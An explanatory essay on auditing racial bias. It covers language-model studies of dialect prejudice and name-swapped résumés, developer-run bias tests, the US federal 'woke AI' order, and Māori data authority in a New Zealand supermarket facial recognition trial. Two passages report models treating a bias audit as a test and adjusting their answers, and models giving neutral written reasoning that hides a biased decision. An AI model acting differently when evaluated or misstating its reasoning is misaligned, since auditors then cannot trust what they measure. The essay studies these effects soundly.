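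If an employer uses a language model to choose whom to interview, an auditor can still compare selection rates and impact ratios. Everything else people use chatbots for is harder to audit.

### Question sets about stereotypes

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) is a widely used set of questions about stereotypes. An item in its style might describe a Black man and a white man waiting outside a shop, and ask which of them was planning to steal something. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A second version adds the missing information to test whether the model uses evidence when it is available.

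Suppose a model answers 100 questions that don't give enough information to answer. It correctly declines to choose 90 times, and in eight of the other ten it picks the person who fits the stereotype. BBQ first scores those ten answers as 2 × 8/10 − 1 = 0.6, where 0 means half the answers fit the stereotype and 1 means all of them do. It then multiplies this by the share of questions the model got wrong, 0.1, which gives a bias score of 0.06. A model that nearly always declines will therefore score close to zero, however biased its few guesses are.

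Asking a model direct questions about race is a reasonable way to measure how often it voices a stereotype, but it reveals little about how the model behaves when nobody asks an obvious question about race. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes earlier research in which GPT-4 showed little or no bias on question sets such as BBQ. Less direct tests found statistically significant bias in every category, with the worst for race.

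Question sets can also contain poor questions. Truong and colleagues cite one from another set, about whether an exchange student's liking for Norwegian salmon affects his choice of activities. It is hard to say whom a wrong answer would harm.

### The origin of the dialect test

African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar, in which "be", for example, can mark something as habitual. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, used the dialect to test models without mentioning race. They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' character.

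The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They put each text into a sentence such as "A person who says ... tends to be", and recorded the probability the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. If "lazy" had a probability of 0.4% after the first text and 0.2% after the second, the model would associate it twice as strongly with the dialect. They also compared 2,000 unrelated tweets in each variety, since people who speak differently may write about different subjects.

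The study covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives the models associated most strongly with the dialect included "dirty", "lazy" and "ignorant", and were more negative than those Americans had used to describe African Americans in any recorded experiment, even in 1933. The models tended to match speakers of the dialect with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the researchers specified first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

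Courts do not decide guilt from tweets, so these figures show that the association can affect a decision, but not how often it would do so in practice. The researchers also tested whether a bias against all dialects, or against any departure from standard English, could explain the results, and found that neither could adequately do so.

The most important finding for auditors concerns human feedback training, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor, GPT-3.5. The table shows how favourable each model's strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

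| How the prompt indicated race | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| It named African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| It used the dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Training greatly improved what the model wrote about African Americans by name but did not significantly change its associations with the dialect. This result comes from a single pair of models, but a comparison of model sizes showed a similar pattern, with larger models showing less open prejudice and more hidden prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues think this happened because developers know about open racism and remove it, whereas nobody was checking for prejudice against a dialect. Kalluri told Stanford HAI that companies were "playing whack-a-mole" and had improved only on the problems critics had noticed.

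### Dialect bias in newer models

The hidden prejudice has persisted in later models. The 19 models Törnberg tested included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they answered yes-or-no questions about matched texts, all 19 were less likely to call the author employable if the text was in African American English, by an average of 31 percentage points. The gap was 77 points for calling the tone professional and 69 for saying the author sounded educated.

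The models may have been reacting partly to informality, because Törnberg's dialect texts contained features such as "ain't" and dropped g's that also occur in casual speech by white Americans. A developer could also argue that a model asked whether a text sounds professional should predict how a typical employer would hear it. That defence is weaker for employability, where copying employers' prejudices is the problem. The study used only 35 pairs of texts. It tested models from 2025 or earlier, so it can't show how the models released in 2026 behave.

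Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate tweets, each in two dialect versions, for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias was larger when a model rated both versions together than when it rated them separately. This is worrying for hiring, where employers compare applicants. The researchers then trained a model to give both versions the same scores. The training reduced the gap on some traits when the model rated one tweet at a time, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to direct comparisons.

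Naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found the same for dialects such as Bavarian. In apparent contrast, Hofmann and colleagues found that models were more positive when race was explicit, but their prompts named African Americans rather than a dialect. Developers may have trained models to be careful when a prompt names African Americans, but not when it names a dialect.

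Other tests examine how models write. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes" and two ways to continue. Five preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". A chatbot with that preference would gradually replace the voice of someone who used it to edit her writing. Making models better at recognising the dialect may not help, because *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) found that one model recognised the dialect's features well but used fewer of them in its replies when its reasoning mode was on.

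### Résumés that differ only in the name

The name test, in which researchers send employers matched applications under different names and count the replies, is older than language models. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an American experiment with over 83,000 applications, in which employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names. Giving the same applications to a language model is cheap, so there are now many such studies, and their results conflict.

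The best-known result comes from a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan. They put 120 names on more than 550 real résumés and had three models match the résumés to over 500 job listings, according to the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024). The models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and Black-associated names 9% of the time, and they never favoured Black men's names over white men's.

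In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, invited only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference is 2.1% of all pairs, about the same gap as among human employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no clear gap.

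The 85% is the share of tests in which white names had a statistically significant advantage, however small, while the 2.1% is the size of the advantage. The two studies also used different kinds of model. Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which turn a résumé and a job listing into lists of numbers and measure how similar they are. These models don't answer questions, so training a chatbot to avoid discrimination would not change them.

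Model version explains part of the disagreement. Among OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.1 points in favour of white names in 2023 to 0.6 in favour of Black names in 2024 and almost nothing in 2026. But Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023, and another large study doesn't fit the trend. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 invented résumés and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. The models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men. Gao and colleagues combined men and women when they compared races, which could conceal such a pattern. For example, a two-point advantage for Black women and a two-point penalty for Black men would cancel out.

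The results of a bias test can depend on how much job context the prompt includes. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found little bias when they used simple prompts that told models not to discriminate. When they added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. If a model interviewed 32% of Black applicants and 20% of white ones, the impact ratio would be 0.63, which fails the four-fifths rule. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications, so a manager who read it would not have noticed the bias.

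The results also depend on what the model is asked to produce. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries instead of choosing whom to interview. Estimates were 1% to 3% higher for men than for women in every case, although several of the interview studies found a preference for women. Differences by race were less consistent.

Names are also a crude signal of race, because they convey class and nationality too, and their meaning varies between countries. *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024) cites a Dutch study in which GPT was less likely to invite applicants with non-Dutch names, including white American ones. This suggests the model penalised foreignness rather than race alone.

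A model may also recognise that it is being tested and adjust its answers. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the same application under four names. The models ranked all four equally every time. When asked what such a request was for, they usually described it as a test of bias. The researchers therefore hid the comparison among applications of differing quality. They still found no racial gap in hiring, lending or medical triage that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any name did.

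This is the best evidence that current models treat names roughly equally in simple tasks. For hiring, it rules out all but a very small penalty in the rankings. It doesn't cover dialect, and its prompts included none of the company details that produced the gaps Karvonen and Marks found.

### Which direction counts as bias

Gao and colleagues consider a preference for either race a failure of equal treatment. Törnberg calls the preference for minority names an overcorrection and suspects that developers fixed the form of discrimination that is easiest for outsiders to test. The University of Washington researchers emphasise the harm to Black men.

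An accidental racial preference is a fault in a screening tool, whichever group it helps. A white applicant who loses an interview because of her name has the same complaint as a Black applicant would. Someone who cares mainly about outcomes might welcome a small advantage for Black applicants as a correction, since human employers still favour white ones. But nobody decided that the correction was needed or how large it should be, and it can vanish or grow when an employer edits the prompt.

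Human review may not catch these faults. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with a simulated AI that had racial preferences. The participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

### Who writes the tests

Developers report their own tests in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. One system card from Anthropic lists three evaluations of "bias and integrity": political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity. Only BBQ tests directly for racial stereotypes, and a model can do well on this kind of test while still penalising a dialect.

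Companies have recently given political bias more publicity. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines fairness as treating opposing political views with equal depth and engagement. Fortune (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on this measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89%. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 with 500 prompts of its own and judged the answers against its own rulebook for how ChatGPT should behave. In both cases the developer defined bias, wrote the test and published the result.

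Academic tests are more independent of the companies, but the groups they concern rarely shape them. Truong and colleagues observe that researchers often choose measures ad hoc and seldom check whether the people described would find the outputs harmful. Haq and Saldías, for instance, used a language model to help draft their dialect prompts, one of which begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and checked them against linguistic guides. They acknowledge that native speakers would have written more natural text, but they wanted to control exactly what differed between prompts.

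Speakers of African American English have contributed more to some other projects. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes ReDial, for which speakers rewrote about 1,200 reasoning problems in the dialect so that researchers could test whether models solve both versions equally well. The paper's own dataset contains 17,479 tweets. A Google model wrote the standard English versions, and three native speakers checked 2,000 of the examples. The paper notes that tests using artificial dialect tend to underestimate the bias, so involving speakers improves the measurement as well as the process.

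Still, writing or checking sentences is a limited role, because the researchers in these projects had already decided what to measure. The tweet study counts a model as unbiased if it continues African American English in the same dialect, but it also cites research in which Black users said they wanted to choose when a model uses the dialect. Some might find unrequested imitation worse than a reply in standard English. If speakers could choose the measure, they might test whether a model follows the user's preference, which neither a stereotype question nor a count of dialect features would capture.

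### The federal definition of "woke AI"

The American government has adopted its own definition. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be "truth-seeking", which includes historical accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

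In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into contracts. Vendors must supply documents such as system cards, and users must have a way to report answers that break the rules. If a vendor does not comply, the agency can end the contract, and the order makes the vendor liable for the cost of removing the model. Fortune described the rules as one of the pressures that had turned complaints of bias into a business risk for AI companies.

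Supporters can point to real failures. The order cites an image generator that changed the race of historical figures such as America's founders, and a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. The image generator's pictures were false, and the other model would fail any paired test. A government that serves people of all political views also has good reason not to buy a model that quietly promotes one of them, and the order regulates only what the government buys.

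The case against the order is that it requires neutrality but is not itself neutral. It calls "diversity, equity and inclusion" a destructive ideology and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism, which are also subjects of research, among the concepts involved. A truthful answer about the racial wealth gap in America has to mention discriminatory housing programmes, but a vendor afraid of losing a contract might train its model to avoid the subject. The order required the budget office to consult other federal officials on the guidance, but gave racialised communities no part in defining bias.

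The word "intentionally" also narrows the neutrality rule. No developer appears to have decided that models should rate speakers of African American English as less employable, so the rule doesn't clearly cover that penalty, much as a lending law that bans only disparate treatment misses unintended effects. A developer who retrained a model to remove the penalty, as Kondapally and colleagues tried to do, would be making an intentional change for the sake of racial fairness. The order does not forbid this, but a cautious vendor could decide that leaving the model alone was safer.

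## Māori authority over data and facial recognition in New Zealand

Advocates for Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand, hold that Māori have authority over data about Māori, including the power to decide who collects it and why. They want more than a say in decisions such as how to define bias, whereas the White House gave racialised communities no say when it defined bias for language models.

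In 2024 a supermarket company began a trial in which it scanned the faces of everyone who entered 25 of its stores. A Māori panel told the country's Privacy Commissioner that it opposed facial recognition in supermarkets, but the commissioner found that the trial complied with the law. New Zealand has since adopted a privacy code that makes organisations weigh the cultural effects of such systems on Māori, but it leaves that judgement to the organisations themselves.

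### Data as a treasure under the Treaty of Waitangi

In 1840 Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi. In the English text, the chiefs gave up sovereignty. Nearly all of them signed the Māori text, te Tiriti o Waitangi, in which they granted the Crown a right to govern but kept *tino rangatiratanga*, or full chiefly authority, over their lands, villages and *taonga* (treasures). Advocates of Māori data sovereignty argue that data about Māori is also a taonga, and that the Treaty therefore protects Māori authority over it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Is your biometric system proportionate*, a guide for organisations, describes this authority as an inherent right over "the collection, ownership and application of their data".

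According to the guide, a face also carries a person's *tapu*, a sacredness that restricts what others may do with it. A facial tattoo, or *moko*, can record a person's ancestors and tribe, so misusing a photograph of it can harm their family and tribe as well as them. This is one reason advocates treat data as a collective matter and not only one of individual privacy.

The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, take a similar position for Indigenous peoples worldwide. Under CARE, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and govern its use. Anyone who works with the data should be able to show how they support Indigenous self-determination, and should put Indigenous peoples' rights and well-being first. The alliance meant CARE to complement the FAIR principles (findable,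 accessible, interoperable and reusable), which help scientists share data but don't address who has the right to share it.

No fairness measure captures the principle of authority to control. A face-matching system with identical error rates for every group would pass a bias audit, but it would violate this principle if Māori had not agreed to it. As a racialised community, Māori can object to unequal errors, as Black Londoners do, and they can also object as a people that signed a treaty.

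That treaty is with the Crown, however, not with private companies such as supermarkets. The guide tells government agencies to consider their Treaty obligations but describes no equivalent duty for private companies. The claim therefore binds a retailer only to the extent that some other law, such as the privacy code, includes it.

### How the supermarkets matched faces

Foodstuffs North Island, the franchisor of more than 300 stores, trialled facial recognition from 8 February to 7 September 2024. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*, the commissioner recommended the trial and monitored it. His office also gave feedback on the safeguards that he later assessed.

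Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) describes the current system. After an assault, a threat or the theft of something valuable, two authorised employees can add the person's picture from security footage to the store's watchlist, where it stays for up to two years. They may not add children or people with disabilities, and stores do not share their lists. The system photographs each shopper who enters and compares the face with the watchlist. It deletes the image within a minute if there is no match. If there is a match, two trained employees must both confirm it before anyone acts.

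The company raised the match threshold from 90% to 92.5% during the trial and has since raised it to 93%. As with British police searches, a higher threshold means fewer false matches but more missed offenders. The company calls this figure an "accuracy level", which is easy to misread as a 93% chance that the match is right, but the trial's results show that the threshold differs from the chance of a correct match.

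| | Number |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned, including repeat visits | 225,972,004 |
| Alerts | 1,742 |
| Alerts that staff confirmed as matches | 1,208 |
| Alerts that staff did not confirm | 534 |

Staff confirmed only 69% of the alerts, although every alert had scored at least 90%. The chance that an alert is right depends on both the score and how many strangers pass the camera for each offender who does.

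Foodstuffs' *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* reports an estimate by Scarlatti, the evaluator Foodstuffs hired, that the trial prevented more than 100 serious incidents. By July 2026 the estimate had reached 369. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest because the comparison stores without cameras stopped reporting regularly, so the evaluation had to rely on changes over time, as Sagen points out in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties. The benefit may still be real, and Māori staff and customers would share in it.

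### The people whom staff wrongly approached

During the trial, staff at a Rotorua supermarket told Te Ani Solomon, a Māori mother, that the store had banned her for theft. She offered three forms of photo identification, according to the Rotorua Daily Post, but they still made her leave. Waatea News' *Facial recognition fails tech and ethics tests* (2024) reports that the staff were looking at a picture of a different Māori woman, who was wearing a cap. Solomon said she felt racially discriminated against. The store called it a "genuine case of human error" (Conchie, *Supermarket facial recognition trial*, 2024).

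RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that staff had wrongly approached nine people, in every case because of human error, and had asked two of them to leave. The true number could be higher. Sagen quotes the commissioner's full report, which estimates that the check by two employees failed up to 13 times. In another 31 cases, staff approached someone but did not record whether the person was a match. In 73 more, the notes were unclear about both whether staff approached the person and whether the person was a match. Sagen counts 117 potential failures in total. Most of these may have been correct matches with poor notes, but the records are too incomplete to confirm this.

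The company's own research suggested that its stores could misidentify 900 shoppers a year. If that covers all 300 or so stores, it means three per store a year, or about 44 over the trial in 25 stores. That is several times the nine errors that RNZ reported.

"Human error" fairly describes a failed check, but the system also played a part, because its alerts prompt staff to approach people. Sagen quotes the evaluator's judgement that facial recognition most likely increases false approaches, since it leads to more approaches overall. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori data ethicist, told the Rotorua Daily Post that staff who check a match often trust the AI over their own judgement. Solomon's identity documents should have been enough to show that the match was wrong, whatever the software's score.

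### What nobody tested for Māori and Pacific people

The commissioner found that scanning every customer was highly intrusive but that the safeguards reduced the intrusion to an acceptable level. But he could not be "completely confident" that the software had overcome technical bias, including against Māori and Pacific people, because it came from overseas and had not been trained on New Zealand's population (Office of the Privacy Commissioner, *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*).

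The trial could not settle the question because, according to Sagen, the stores kept no records of the ethnicity of the people they misidentified. Even with those records, nine cases would have been too few. If 30% of shoppers were Māori, five or more of the nine people wrongly approached would be Māori about one time in ten by chance alone.

The 534 unconfirmed alerts would have been much better evidence if staff had noted each person's apparent ethnicity, because the standard error of the Māori share would have been only about two percentage points. An auditor would also have needed the ethnic mix of the shoppers and of the watchlists, because the mix of suspects affects who is falsely matched, as it does in British police searches. The system now deletes the image behind each alert at midnight, which protects privacy but prevents anyone from checking later. Recording ethnicity would create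 more data about Māori, and on the advocates' view Māori should decide whether a supermarket may record it.

The commissioner expected Foodstuffs North Island to monitor how skin tone affects accuracy and the way stores respond. The company's August 2026 assessment mentions regular reviews for bias and an American evaluation of the software, but gives no accuracy figures by ethnicity or skin tone.

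Biometric Update's *BixeLab report shows NZ selfie biometric system accurate for all* describes a local test of a different system, a government identity service, which showed "no significant bias", with slightly higher false positive rates for Māori and Pacific people. The result is reassuring about that service, but it is weak evidence about the supermarkets' software, because the service compares a selfie with one claimed identity, while the supermarkets compare passing shoppers with a list of suspects.

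### The duty to weigh cultural effects

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (2025) has applied to new systems since 3 November 2025. It took full effect on 3 August 2026, when it began to cover systems already in use. An organisation must show that its system works, that no less intrusive method would work as well and that it has reasonable safeguards. It must also believe, "on reasonable grounds", that the processing is proportionate to its likely effects on people. In reaching that belief it must take into account three things:

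- the privacy risk, which includes a higher risk of misidentification for some ethnic groups
- whether the benefit outweighs that risk
- "the cultural impacts and effects of biometric processing on Māori"

A public benefit, such as safety, only has to outweigh the risk, while a private benefit, such as less theft, must outweigh it by a substantial degree.

The commissioner's guide calls for organisations to make a reasonable effort to identify a system's cultural effects. An organisation should consider whether to consult the Māori whose data it will collect, whether its plans fit Māori customs and data sovereignty, and whether Māori will help to oversee or audit the system. It may need outside advice. Leaving a harmful effect unaddressed makes the system harder to justify but not automatically unlawful. Consent helps but is not mandatory.

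The organisation is the first to judge all this. Advocacy groups and some government bodies doubted that companies would assess themselves objectively, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Summary of submissions* (2025). Some wanted companies to be required to publish their assessments, but the office replied that it probably lacked the power to make such a rule. A shopper can complain to the commissioner, who can examine whether a company's grounds were reasonable. A company that listened, disagreed and wrote down its reasons would be in a much stronger position than one that ignored Māori altogether.

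The assessment by Foodstuffs North Island is one example of how a company can comply. The company hired two Māori data consultants and compared its system with a governance model published by Te Kāhui Raraunga, a Māori trust. It is still talking to representatives of *iwi* (tribes) and to its Māori employees. It keeps the data in New Zealand, and people it misidentifies can choose a redress process based on Māori custom. These changes affect how the company uses the system. The company's summary of its reasoning concludes that facial recognition is proportionate, but does not include what the consultants or the iwi advised.

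Te Waha Nui's *Māori concern over data privacy puts spotlight on Privacy Commissioner* (2025) reports that Tahu Kukutai, the demographer named first on that governance model, feared before the Code was final that it would give Indigenous concerns too little power. Some organisations instead objected that the draft singled out one group. The Treaty is a good reason to single out Māori culture and authority, but it does not explain why Pacific people, who may face the same technical bias, have no clause of their own. The Code protects them only through its general rule on misidentification.

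Enforcement has had little time to develop. In late September 2026 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner was still writing facial recognition guidance for shops and had no release date, according to its *How retailers can protect personal information* (2026). Solomon instead took a discrimination claim to the Human Rights Review Tribunal. She was still pursuing it in December 2024, according to RNZ's *Woman wrongly kicked out over Foodstuffs facial recognition fail* (2024).

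The heads of a dozen large companies publicly backed facial recognition soon after the commissioner's report, although he had said it was "not a green light" for general use. By June 2026 the hardware chain Bunnings was using it in 32 North Island stores, according to Local Matters' *Facial recognition rollout reaches Mangawhai* (2026). On 4 December the supermarket group Woolworths disclosed a trial in two Auckland stores. News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026) reports that the company cited a 360% rise in incidents with weapons over four years. Under the Code, a company must weigh the effects on Māori before it begins a trial, but it does not yet have to show that the system works.

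### Who may refuse, and on whose behalf

The Māori Reference Panel, which advises the commissioner, gave the clearest refusal. RNZ's *Facial recognition technology supported by big name retailers* (2025) reports that the panel objected because people need supermarkets for food, anyone barred from a store has few alternatives in a market dominated by two companies, and the scanning would put the whole population under surveillance because of a small minority. Warner's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that the panel also thought the technology could harm Māori customers disproportionately. The commissioner was applying the Privacy Act because the Code was not yet in force, so the case did not test the Code's new duty. But the Code would not have given the panel a veto.

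If Māori did have a veto, someone would have to decide who held it. The guide mentions families, *hapū* (subtribes), iwi, individuals and communities, and leaves the organisation to decide whom to approach. A company can therefore choose the people most likely to agree, or rely on employees who may not feel free to object. Unlike most racialised communities, many iwi have governing bodies that can make a decision and answer to their members for it. But a shopper in Auckland may belong to an iwi based hundreds of kilometres away, or have no contact with one. The commissioner's panel could speak for Māori nationally, but the commissioner's office, not an iwi, consults it and decides what to do with its answer.

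Māori can also disagree among themselves. A Māori checkout worker threatened with a knife by a customer may want the cameras, while Solomon wants to stop them from spreading. Under collective authority, one of them will lose, and it could be Solomon. The guide suggests that it may sometimes be right not to put individual privacy ahead of collective benefit, so an iwi could accept a system that some of its members reject.

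A Māori veto over face scanning would also be hard to limit to Māori. The software has to scan a face before it can identify the person, and exempting Māori would require it to guess every shopper's ethnicity, which is even more intrusive. In practice, the veto would stop the scanning for everyone. Other customers could fairly object that they had no say, although the retailer already decides without them.

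Other powers are easier to separate. An iwi could control how long a store keeps the iwi's members on a watchlist, or commission an independent test of whether the software misidentifies Māori more often than other people. The commissioner's guide asks organisations to consider a Māori role in oversight and audit, but the Code does not require one.
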